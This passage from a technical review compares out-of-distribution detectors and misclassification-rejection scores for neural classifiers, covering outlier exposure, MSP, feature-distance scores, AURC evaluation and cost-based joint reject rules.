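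A better density model can even be a worse detector. Li and colleagues take ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. In OOD detection, AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random OOD input as more foreign than a random ID input. A model with the correct mean of 0 achieves 0.855, because it also treats large negative values as foreign. A model centred far below zero fits the ID data badly but achieves 0.921, because it flags only high values, where the OOD data lie.

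In another of their examples, the training set covers 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each cat breed is about 100 times as frequent as each dog breed. A model that captures the breeds accurately then gives an ordinary dog a much lower density than an ordinary cat. This difference doesn't help detect out-of-distribution images, such as aeroplanes.

The problem also occurs outside toy cases. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting pictures of textures as out-of-distribution, although it did reasonably well on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. When they added noise to the texture pictures, the model often reconstructed the originals accurately, though it had never trained on them.

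### Training with sample outliers

Developers can also collect outliers to stand in for unknown OOD inputs. The most direct method is to train a network to tell ID inputs from these outliers, which estimates the ratio of the two densities without estimating either one. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this approach to flag individual pixels as OOD.

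Three other methods train the classifier itself on the outliers. One adds an extra class for them. Outlier exposure keeps the original classes but trains the network to give them equal probabilities on an outlier. Energy fine-tuning pushes the energy of ID inputs below one limit and the energy of outliers above another.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what these methods would learn with unlimited data. Let q(x) be the probability that x is ID and not one of the sample outliers, and let m(x) be the posterior of the most probable of K classes. The extra class and energy fine-tuning both give a score that ranks inputs by q(x), and therefore by the density ratio. Outlier exposure, when MSP serves as the score, gives

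q(x) [m(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

This formula's score depends on both how likely an input is to be ID and how certain its label is. Suppose the two classes are cat and dog. A photograph that is certainly ID but equally likely to show either animal has q = 1 and m = 0.5, so its score is 0.5. A photograph of an aeroplane that is certainly an outlier has q = 0, and its score is also 0.5. Even a perfectly trained network would give both photographs the same score, although q(x) separates them completely.

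All these methods assume that the sample outliers resemble the OOD inputs that will arrive later. Li and colleagues tested this by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### The case against detectors built on classifiers

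Li and colleagues' main argument is against detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. Logit scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known class to choose, and feature scores measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training examples. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution. A network trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what separates both from dogs, so a dog may share the features the network uses to recognise trucks. On this view, a better score cannot solve the problem, because the network never learned the information needed to tell them apart.

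In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. With dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The set-up favours the critics, because a network can separate three such different classes without learning the finer features of animals. Still, the result shows that high ID accuracy is compatible with near-useless OOD detection.

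Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information the features of larger networks contain. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they gave a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, labelled examples of both ID and OOD features that no real detector would have in advance. The oracle still could not cleanly separate the two groups on difficult OOD sets. With the largest network tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the usual 1,000.

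They call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which goes too far. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If the OOD features lay in the middle of a ring of ID clusters, no flat boundary would separate the two, but a distance score might. The oracle's failure is evidence, but not proof, that the features lack the necessary information.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, calculated from ID and OOD examples together, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For Vision Transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. The features already contained the relevant directions, but the standard distance obscured them by including irrelevant ones.

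Choosing those directions requires examples of the OOD inputs, and the choice does not transfer to other OOD datasets. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. But some improvement seems possible without OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the main directions of the training features, which broadly improved the scores on convolutional networks. Their tests used smaller image datasets than ImageNet.

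Logit scores fail in both ways expected from the four-cell table. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable even though the photographs are ID. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A detector set to catch more OOD images would therefore also flag many ambiguous ID ones.

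In the opposite case, the networks were confident about OOD images. On the "striped" class of a texture dataset, all the logit scores did about as well as chance. If some of those pictures show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, confidence in that label would be justified. A broader test used 14 networks and three OOD datasets. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. This share, called the miss rate below, would be 95% for a random score.

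The same test on text shows why a missed detection is not always harmful. Li and colleagues used a language model that classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Its miss rate on SNLI, a dataset made from image captions, was at least 95% with every logit score, no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so the model may have labeled many of the missed inputs correctly, as with the blurred cat.

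Epistemic uncertainty is an imperfect signal for OOD detection. Models often disagree about inputs unlike their training data, but this uncertainty shrinks with more ID data, while the density ratio stays the same. Li and colleagues fitted a probabilistic final layer to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. Its OOD detection got worse with more training data, until it was close to that of a single fixed model. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 and found that the methods' rankings for OOD detection and for finding avoidable error were almost unrelated.

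*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that higher ID accuracy did not reliably mean better OOD detection. Li and colleagues report that the two rise together among weaker ImageNet networks but are much less closely related above about 75% accuracy. Some of the best networks had seen the supposedly OOD classes during pre-training, which greatly improved detection but hardly changed ID accuracy.

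### How useful the detectors are in practice

A detector can still be useful if it doesn't estimate the right quantity exactly. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a large collection of ordinary photographs as sample outliers, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The table gives miss rates for MSP.

| OOD test images | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure |
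|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 75.5% | 47.4% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 60.4% | 54.1% | 80.6% | 84.6% |

Sample outliers virtually solved the problem of detecting classroom photographs, but helped much less, or not at all, with images similar to the in-distribution ones. The similar images are probably more dangerous, because a doctor would notice a classroom photograph among the scans but might not notice an unfamiliar disease. In-distribution accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

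Li and colleagues found larger losses in a test on CIFAR-10, where outlier exposure noticeably lowered ID accuracy and reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. They used a different network and different outliers, which may explain the disagreement about ID accuracy. The loss under covariate shift matters for anyone who expects blurred or noisy images, because outlier exposure may train the network to assign low confidence to images it could have classified correctly.

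Uncertainty about an input's label can also help detect whether the input is OOD, even though these are different questions. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two scores on CIFAR-100 images, using CIFAR-10 networks with an extra outlier class. The probability of being ID alone had a miss rate of 72.0%. The highest probability given to any of the ten real classes, which also reflects how clear the label is, had a miss rate of 55.2%. The ID probability would be the better score if the outliers used in training matched the later OOD inputs, but here they did not, and the information about the label helped. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend the second score when developers don't know what OOD inputs to expect.

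Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested detectors on a more practical task, diagnosing diseases from photographs of apple leaves. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and the sample outliers were 1,600 images of unrelated objects.

| Method | Accuracy on leaves | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, no extra training | 93.4% | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
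| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra outlier class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without extra training, the energy score performed practically the same as MSP, although Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. Training with outliers made a large difference and reduced accuracy only slightly. The extra class gave a near-perfect result, whereas Li and colleagues' network failed to recognise hamsters and mice as foreign. This is probably because apple leaves all look alike, so a network can learn to reject almost anything else, while a hamster resembles one of the known classes. Shah's study is small and has a single author, and none of its test sets contained leaves from other plants or leaves with diseases missing from the training data.

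The ordinary leaf classifier's features also held information that its softmax output did not use. On the flowers, the distance to the five nearest training examples had an AUROC of 0.81 without any training on outliers. Shah gives MSP's AUROC as 0.58 in one place and 0.415 in another, both far lower. This supports using features instead of logits, but using features does not help when they overlap, as with the cats and dogs.

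Choosing a detector is also difficult, because the best one varies with the network and the OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that uses the geometry of a network's training features to shortlist detectors, without any OOD data for that network. The best detectors on these shortlists came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single choice did, but a user without OOD data would not know which detector on a shortlist is best.

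Success on images may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no labelled OOD examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance scores did best, but even choosing the best one for each setting after the fact gave an average AUROC of only 0.553.

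## What experiments show when one score does both jobs

Researchers usually test a confidence score on either ID errors or OOD inputs, but Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both. The table gives MSP's AUROC for each task, where 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Classifier | Errors | OOD inputs | Source of the OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.91 | Other characters, photographs, noise |
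| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Scenes, noise |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.90 | Scenes, noise |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.82 | 0.94 | Product reviews, other film reviews |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 topics | 0.89 | 0.75 | Posts on five other topics |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 0.96 | 0.61 | Weblogs |

MSP beat chance every time, but the text classifiers give less support than the photograph classifiers for treating error detection and OOD detection as one task. The two figures were close on photographs. For film reviews, MSP was much better at detecting OOD inputs than errors, and for newsgroup posts it was much worse. The low figure for weblogs is hard to interpret because weblogs contain the same parts of speech as news articles. MSP averaged 93% on weblog words, and many of the predicted labels may have been right.

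*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and turning existing datasets into tests for it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. The paper reports that ODIN beats MSP, which it calls the state of the art, by a large margin at OOD detection. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) reports that ODIN was tested only on OOD inputs very unlike the training data, and not on ID errors.

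### How OOD detection can improve at the expense of error detection

A score can beat MSP on an OOD benchmark without separating OOD inputs any better from correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how. OOD benchmarks compare OOD inputs with all ID inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for OOD detection is

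a × P(correct above OOD) + (1 − a) × P(misclassified above OOD),

where each P is the chance that a random ID input of that kind has a higher score than a random OOD input. The AUROC rises if correct predictions move further above the OOD inputs. It also rises if misclassified ID inputs move up towards the correct ones, although this makes errors harder to reject.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of ID inputs. Score A has the same distribution on misclassified inputs as on OOD inputs, and it is higher for a random correct prediction than for a random OOD input 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for OOD detection and 0.90 for error detection. Score B equals A on correct predictions and OOD inputs, but has the same distribution on misclassified inputs as on correct predictions. Its AUROC is 0.90 for OOD detection and 0.50, chance level, for error detection. At any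 threshold, a classifier using B accepts the same correct predictions and OOD inputs as one using A, but it typically accepts many more errors.

This arithmetic also affects how to read Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, because one passage in their paper describes the ID group as only the correctly classified test images, and another describes it as all test images. Their CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified 20.7% of images. If the misclassified images had the same distribution of MSP values as OOD images, an AUROC of 0.90 measured on correctly classified images alone would be about 0.82 on the full test set.

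Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern when they compared the energy score with MSP. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and took OOD images from iNaturalist. With thresholds that accepted equal shares of ID images, energy let through fewer OOD images than MSP. When the thresholds instead accepted equal shares of correctly classified ID images, energy was no better than MSP at rejecting OOD images and worse at rejecting errors. Its advantage on the OOD benchmark came from giving misclassified ID images better scores. The comparison covers only one network and one OOD dataset, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

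The formulas for the two scores suggest why this happens. An ambiguous photograph with logits of 9, 8.9 and 1 has an MSP of 0.52 and an energy of −9.6. A clear one with logits of 6, 1 and 1 has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −6.0. Since low energy counts as a sign of an ID input, the energy score ranks the ambiguous photograph as more likely to be ID. That may be sensible for OOD detection, but the ambiguous photograph is far more likely to get a wrong label.

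MSP confuses some ID inputs with OOD inputs, but mostly ones that the classifier would get wrong. Xia and Bouganis conclude that this confusion does little harm if the system should reject both misclassified ID inputs and OOD inputs. They also argue that, for the same reason, such a system may not need to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Methods for OOD detection on a joint benchmark

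Kim and colleagues had already found that popular OOD methods could make error detection worse. They compared MSP with ten other methods on two benchmarks, one built from CIFAR-100 and one from ImageNet. Each benchmark had near-OOD images from classes related to the training classes and far-OOD images from unrelated classes. The table shows some of the ImageNet results for a network trained on 200 classes. ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, and OpenMax adjusts the softmax to leave some probability for an unknown class.

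| Method | Accuracy | Errors, AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) | Near-OOD, AUROC | Caltech objects, AUROC | Food, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.1% | 42.1 | 0.775 | 0.831 | 0.807 |
| OpenMax | 81.3% | 59.1 | 0.756 | 0.880 | 0.675 |
| ReAct | 81.1% | 67.3 | 0.753 | 0.855 | 0.682 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 80.8% | 74.1 | 0.779 | 0.845 | 0.635 |
| Outlier exposure | 83.2% | 34.4 | 0.792 | 0.849 | 0.813 |
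| Ensemble of five networks | 84.3% | 29.6 | 0.791 | 0.870 | 0.807 |

OpenMax and ReAct were better than MSP at detecting Caltech objects but much worse at ranking ID errors. ReAct and MSP had the same accuracy, so ReAct's higher AURC (67.3, compared with 42.1 for MSP) comes entirely from worse ranking. OpenMax and ReAct were also much worse than MSP at detecting food, so they were not better at OOD detection in general.

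Methods designed to detect ID errors harmed OOD detection less than OOD methods harmed error detection. CRL trains a network to be more confident about examples it has often classified correctly. It lowered the AURC for errors to 36.5 and was slightly better than MSP on every OOD set in the ImageNet benchmark.

The ensemble had the best results both for rejecting errors alone and for rejecting errors and OOD images together. About half of its improvement in AURC over the single network, from 42.1 to 29.6, reflects fewer errors rather than better ranking. With perfect ranking, the AURC would be 19.1 for the single network and 13.0 for the ensemble.

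Outlier exposure gave conflicting results on the two benchmarks. On the CIFAR benchmark, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.749 to 0.961, but the AURC for errors worsened, rising from 75.3 to 93.6, and near-OOD detection declined slightly. On ImageNet, it improved both error detection and OOD detection. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of outliers. The ImageNet outliers were almost half a million photographs from other ImageNet classes, which may also have helped the network learn better features.

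They conclude that near-OOD images are much harder than errors to separate from correct predictions, because MSP had an AURC of 283 for near-OOD images and 42 for errors. Most of that difference comes from the number of images in each group. The test contained 10,000 near-OOD images and only about 1,900 errors, so even a perfect ranking would give AURCs of 192 and 19. Normalised AURC, on which a random order scores 1, is 0.25 for near-OOD images and 0.14 for errors, so near-OOD images are still harder to separate, but the gap is much smaller than in raw AURC.

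A detector can also score well on an OOD benchmark by picking up artifacts of image processing. Earlier work reported an AUROC of 98.2% for the Mahalanobis score with a CIFAR-100 classifier and LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, as the OOD data. The usual small version of LSUN contains artificial noise from faulty resizing, which a simple measure of smoothness can detect. Kim and colleagues resized the original photographs properly and got an AUROC of 51.8%, close to chance. They also reduced the number of training classes to 40, so the noise may not explain the whole drop.

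### A wider range of failures

The largest test of whether any score works for several kinds of failure came from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They used six sources of images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wildlife cameras, tissue samples and a set of ImageNet categories. Besides ordinary test images, they included four kinds of shift:

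- corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths;
- unfamiliar subclasses of a known class, such as a new breed of ape for a classifier that has a class for apes;
- new classes in a similar setting, such as an animal that the wildlife classifier never saw in training;
- new classes in a different setting, such as house numbers shown to a classifier for animals and vehicles.

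They compared MSP with entropy, the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis score and several methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The table gives AURC × 1,000 for three of the scores on a Vision Transformer.

| Classifier and test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
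|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, its own test set | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, facing CIFAR-10 images | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| SVHN, its own test set | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| SVHN, facing CIFAR-10 images | 52.7 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, their own test set | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Wildlife cameras, facing new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |

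On the CIFAR-100 test set, the Mahalanobis score had an AURC about 50% higher than MSP. When the SVHN classifier faced CIFAR-10 images, the order was reversed, with 48.8 for Mahalanobis and 52.7 for MSP. A user who chose a score from only one of these tests would therefore choose the worse score for the other. The wildlife results show that Mahalanobis was not reliably better on new classes either.

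The differences on new classes are larger than they look. When the CIFAR-100 classifier is tested with CIFAR-10 images as the new classes, more than half of the inputs are OOD, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 169. MSP is 69 points above that minimum and Mahalanobis is 50 above it. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified ID images out of these tests, so a score could not improve its result by moving errors closer to correct predictions, as energy had done in Xia and Bouganis's comparison.

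They found that no published method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The OOD methods had an advantage mainly on new classes in a different setting, and lost most of it when the new classes resembled the old ones. The softmax baselines generally did better on corrupted inputs and unfamiliar subclasses.

Two of the trained methods did beat MSP on ordinary tissue images, with AURCs of 4.1 and 5.0, compared with 10.1 for plain MSP and 6.9 for MSP with dropout. The "baselines" include both versions of MSP, and a developer still has to choose between them because the better one changed from test to test. On tissue samples from unfamiliar hospitals, for instance, the Vision Transformer had an AURC of 62.5 with plain MSP and 304 with dropout.

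Using AURC also reversed a result that had favored ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the true class. Its inventors reported that it ranked errors better than MSP with dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this using failure AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the smaller convolutional network had an AURC of 67.0 with dropout and 72.7 with ConfidNet, so a user would see fewer accepted errors with dropout.

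Splitting uncertainty into types did not settle which score to use. In theory, disagreement between the dropout runs should be highest on new classes, while the average entropy of the runs should work better on ordinary test images. Average entropy did work better on ordinary images, but disagreement had no such advantage under shift.

### Ranking lost to rounding

Some comparisons put MSP at a disadvantage because of rounding. In 32-bit floating point, the top softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit is more than about 17 above all the others. Two predictions with logit leads of 20 and 30 therefore get the same MSP.

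Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem after storing logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, then found that 32-bit numbers also caused it. On CIFAR-10, 82% of the Vision Transformer's predictions had an MSP of exactly 1. Switching to 64-bit numbers reduced this share to 2%, raised failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 and lowered AURC from 3.48 to 0.95, without changing any predicted labels. The switch made little difference for smaller convolutional networks, whose outputs are less extreme.

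A new score can therefore appear to beat MSP on a Vision Transformer only because it avoids these ties. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also reorder predictions that were not tied, so 64-bit precision gives a cleaner comparison.

### Which findings have held

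The advantage of simple scores on ID errors has held up well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on four image datasets, using both convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, and identified groups of scores whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best. Simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities dominated error detection on both types of network. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat MSP and other logit-based scores at this task. In Heng and Soh's tests on images, however, the logit margin, another simple score, beat MSP.

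Newer results for OOD inputs favour feature scores more than the results of Jaeger and colleagues did. On convolutional networks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that margin scores were best when the OOD images resembled the training data, and that scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar. On Vision Transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly the main directions of the training features could reproduce a new input's features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also report that no score beat MSP across all sources of failure in one medical benchmark, while feature scores led in another that focused on OOD detection.

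Shin and Kim's results on ImageNet classifiers qualify the claim that nothing beats MSP across a broad range of shifts. They combined MSP with a feature score. To compute the feature score, they removed the main directions of variation from an input's features and measured how far the remainder was from that of correctly classified training images with the same predicted label. The combined score matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 network-shift pairs. Its losses in the other three were no larger than the variation between random seeds.

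Many of the gains were small, however, and the count of 382 includes ties. Of two versions of the same Vision Transformer, the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. The biggest improvements were on natural shifts, such as artistic renditions and objects photographed in unusual positions.

Shin and Kim's experiments also help explain why feature scores did poorly on errors. Comparing an input with examples of its predicted class, instead of the whole training set, raised the AUROC of the feature score alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the feature score with MSP, the same change added only about 0.2 points on the standard validation images, because MSP already contained most of that information. Their method improves on MSP by supplementing it, and feature scores alone still ranked errors worse than MSP did.

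### Should a detector look for failures or for novelty?

These comparisons depend on which inputs a detector ought to reject. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the stated purpose of most OOD papers is to detect classifier failures, but that their experiments test whether a score can separate one dataset from another. In their example, a classifier distinguishes apes from bears. People may disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier, but anyone who knows it is an ape can check whether the classifier called it one. Jaeger and colleagues would therefore judge a score by whether the predictions it rejects are wrong.

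Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, define the task around this idea. In their "model-specific" version, a detector should reject exactly the inputs that the deployed classifier would mislabel. The table compares this target with four others they discuss. A dash means the target leaves out that kind of input.

| Input | Conventional OOD label | OOD label that accepts covariate shift | OOD label that rejects covariate shift | ID errors and new classes | Model-specific |
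|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, labelled correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ID, labelled wrongly | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Covariate shift, labelled correctly | – | Accept | Reject | – | Accept |
| Covariate shift, labelled wrongly | – | Accept | Reject | – | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Averly and Chao accept an input only if the classifier labels it correctly, and they show that the two rules for covariate shift are special cases of this one. Rejecting every blurred cat is right if the classifier gets all ordinary photographs right and all blurred ones wrong, while accepting every blurred cat is right if it gets both kinds right. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, so either rule will reject some correct labels or accept some wrong ones.

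In one set of experiments on ImageNet classifiers, the score that best detected new classes was not always the best at detecting errors. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) often beat newer scores at detecting misclassified images, both in-distribution and under covariate shift. Classifiers that were more robust to covariate shift also made errors that were easier to detect.

The choice of target also affects the threshold. OOD researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of all ID inputs. If the classifier is 80% accurate, at least 15 of every 95 accepted ID predictions must then be wrong, however good the score is. Averly and Chao instead accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs. With a perfect score, the detector could then reject every error, and the higher threshold would usually make it reject more OOD inputs too.

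Evaluating a detector on OOD labels therefore rewards it for accepting in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If OOD includes covariate shift, it also rewards the detector for rejecting inputs that the classifier gets right. This evaluation can also hide a drop in how well a score separates wrong predictions from correct ones, as in the comparison between energy and MSP. For someone who only wants fewer wrong labels from a particular classifier, misclassification is clearly a better detection target than OOD status.

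Some users need to know when inputs are new, even if the classifier labels them correctly. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and the classifier still labels 95% of the new images correctly. A test based on failures favors a score that accepts those images, which suits doctors who need a diagnosis. But engineers who want to know about the new scanner before accuracy falls need a detector that responds to the change in the images.

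A failure label also groups different problems together. Withholding a label counts as a success both for a dog seen from behind and for an aeroplane. A person can label the dog, but if aeroplanes keep appearing, the developers may need to add a class. Kim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a new traffic sign, where knowing that the sign is new is more useful than knowing only that the predicted label is probably wrong.

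Sometimes there is no classifier whose failures could define the target. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an outlier label suits anomaly detection, where the data may have no labels. A separate OOD label is also practical when developers expect to replace their classifier, because each new version may fail on different inputs.

Li and colleagues agree with Jaeger and colleagues that OOD tests are poorly matched to scores built on classifiers, but they would change the scores, while Jaeger and colleagues would change the test. If the score is meant to detect classification failures, low confidence in an ambiguous ID photograph is no longer a fault, since the predicted label may well be wrong. High confidence in a wrong label for an image from a new class is a fault whether the score is meant to detect failures or OOD inputs.

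## Rejecting likely errors and foreign inputs together

A system meant to reject both likely ID errors and OOD inputs must account for both risks in a single decision about each input. Researchers call this task selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD).

### The joint rule

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best possible decision for known distributions. They give each kind of mistake a weight: 1 − c_in − c_out for releasing a wrong label on an ID input, c_in for rejecting an ID input, and c_out for accepting an OOD input. The total cost is

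(1 − c_in − c_out) P_in(wrong label, accepted) + c_in P_in(rejected) + c_out P_out(accepted).

Let e(x) be the probability that the best label is wrong if x is ID, which is one minus the highest class posterior. Accepting the inputs near x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) p_in(x) e(x) + c_out p_out(x) to the cost, and rejecting them adds c_in p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule:

reject x if (1 − c_in − c_out) e(x) + c_out p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

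If c_out = 0, the density ratio disappears and the rule becomes Chow's rule, which rejects x when e(x) is above c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in + c_out = 1, the error term disappears and the system rejects x when the density ratio is above the same value.

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3, the system rejects an input when 0.6 times its error probability plus 0.3 times its density ratio exceeds 0.1.

| Input | Error probability | Density ratio | Error term | Density term | Sum | Decision |
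|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unclear | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Slightly unusual | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Slightly unclear and slightly unusual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Reject |
| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | Reject |
| Confidently labelled but foreign | 0.001 | 2 | 0.0006 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Reject |

The third input shows what a joint rule adds. Neither risk alone justifies a rejection, but together they do.

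If MSP equals the true posterior, the rule is a threshold on MSP that varies by input. In this example, the system requires an MSP of at least 0.83 when the density ratio is 0 and 0.93 when it is 0.2. Above a ratio of one-third, no MSP is high enough.

### What the weights assume about OOD inputs

The weights c_in and c_out hide an assumption about how common OOD inputs are. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule of the same form that states the OOD share openly. Let an ID error cost 1, rejecting an ID input ε₁, predicting on an OOD input ε₂ and rejecting an OOD input ε₃. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, the best system will

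reject x if e(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) × π/(1 − π) × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > ε₁.

Dividing the rule in the worked example by 0.6 gives an equivalent rule that rejects an input when e(x) plus half the density ratio exceeds one-sixth. Rejecting an ID input is therefore treated as one-sixth as bad as an error. If rejecting an OOD input carries no penalty, the factor of one-half fits a system in which a third of inputs are OOD and accepting one is as bad as an error, but it also fits a system in which 10% are OOD and accepting one is 4.5 times as bad. Developers who pick c_in and c_out directly should check which combination they have assumed.

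The rule also covers the faulty sensor, which Chow's rule could not handle. Suppose 1% of readings come from this sensor, whose output is spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the rest come from the two normal distributions. With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0, the system accepts measurements between 1.11 and 3.71 on either side of zero. It rejects those closer to zero because their labels are uncertain, and those further out because they probably come from the faulty sensor. If only one reading in a million comes from the sensor, the outer limit moves to 6.08, so the system still rejects a reading of 8.

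Developers often know neither the OOD share nor the costs, so Franc and colleagues offer a second version in which developers set the minimum share of ID inputs and the maximum share of OOD inputs to accept. Within these limits, the best system minimises the error rate on accepted ID inputs. It rejects x when e(x) + μ p_out(x)/p_in(x) is above λ, with μ and λ chosen to meet the limits.

This version does not require the OOD share, but the share still affects the mix of accepted inputs. If a system accepts 80% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs, ID inputs make up 99.9% of accepted inputs when 1% of all inputs are OOD, but only 88.9% when half are. A third version sets a minimum for this percentage, so it does require the OOD share.

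### Why MSP can miss an unseen class

Narasimhan and colleagues show that MSP can fail even when the OOD inputs all belong to one extra class that resembles the known ones. Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs also receives photographs of foxes. The table gives the true probabilities of all three animals for two photographs.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | MSP of a perfect cat-and-dog classifier |
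|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.5% | 9.5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Second | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.90 |

The classifier's probabilities for cat and dog must sum to one, so they leave out the probability of a fox. Any threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) will accept both photographs or reject both, although the second almost certainly shows a fox.

The best OOD detector in this setting puts a threshold on the probability of the unseen class. If c_in and c_out are both 0.5 and foxes make up 10% of inputs, it rejects a photograph when the probability that it shows a fox is above 10%. It therefore accepts the first photograph and rejects the second.

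In the paper's example, the nine known classes are equally probable at every input. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore always 1/9, so a threshold on it either accepts every input or rejects every input, however probable the unseen tenth class is.

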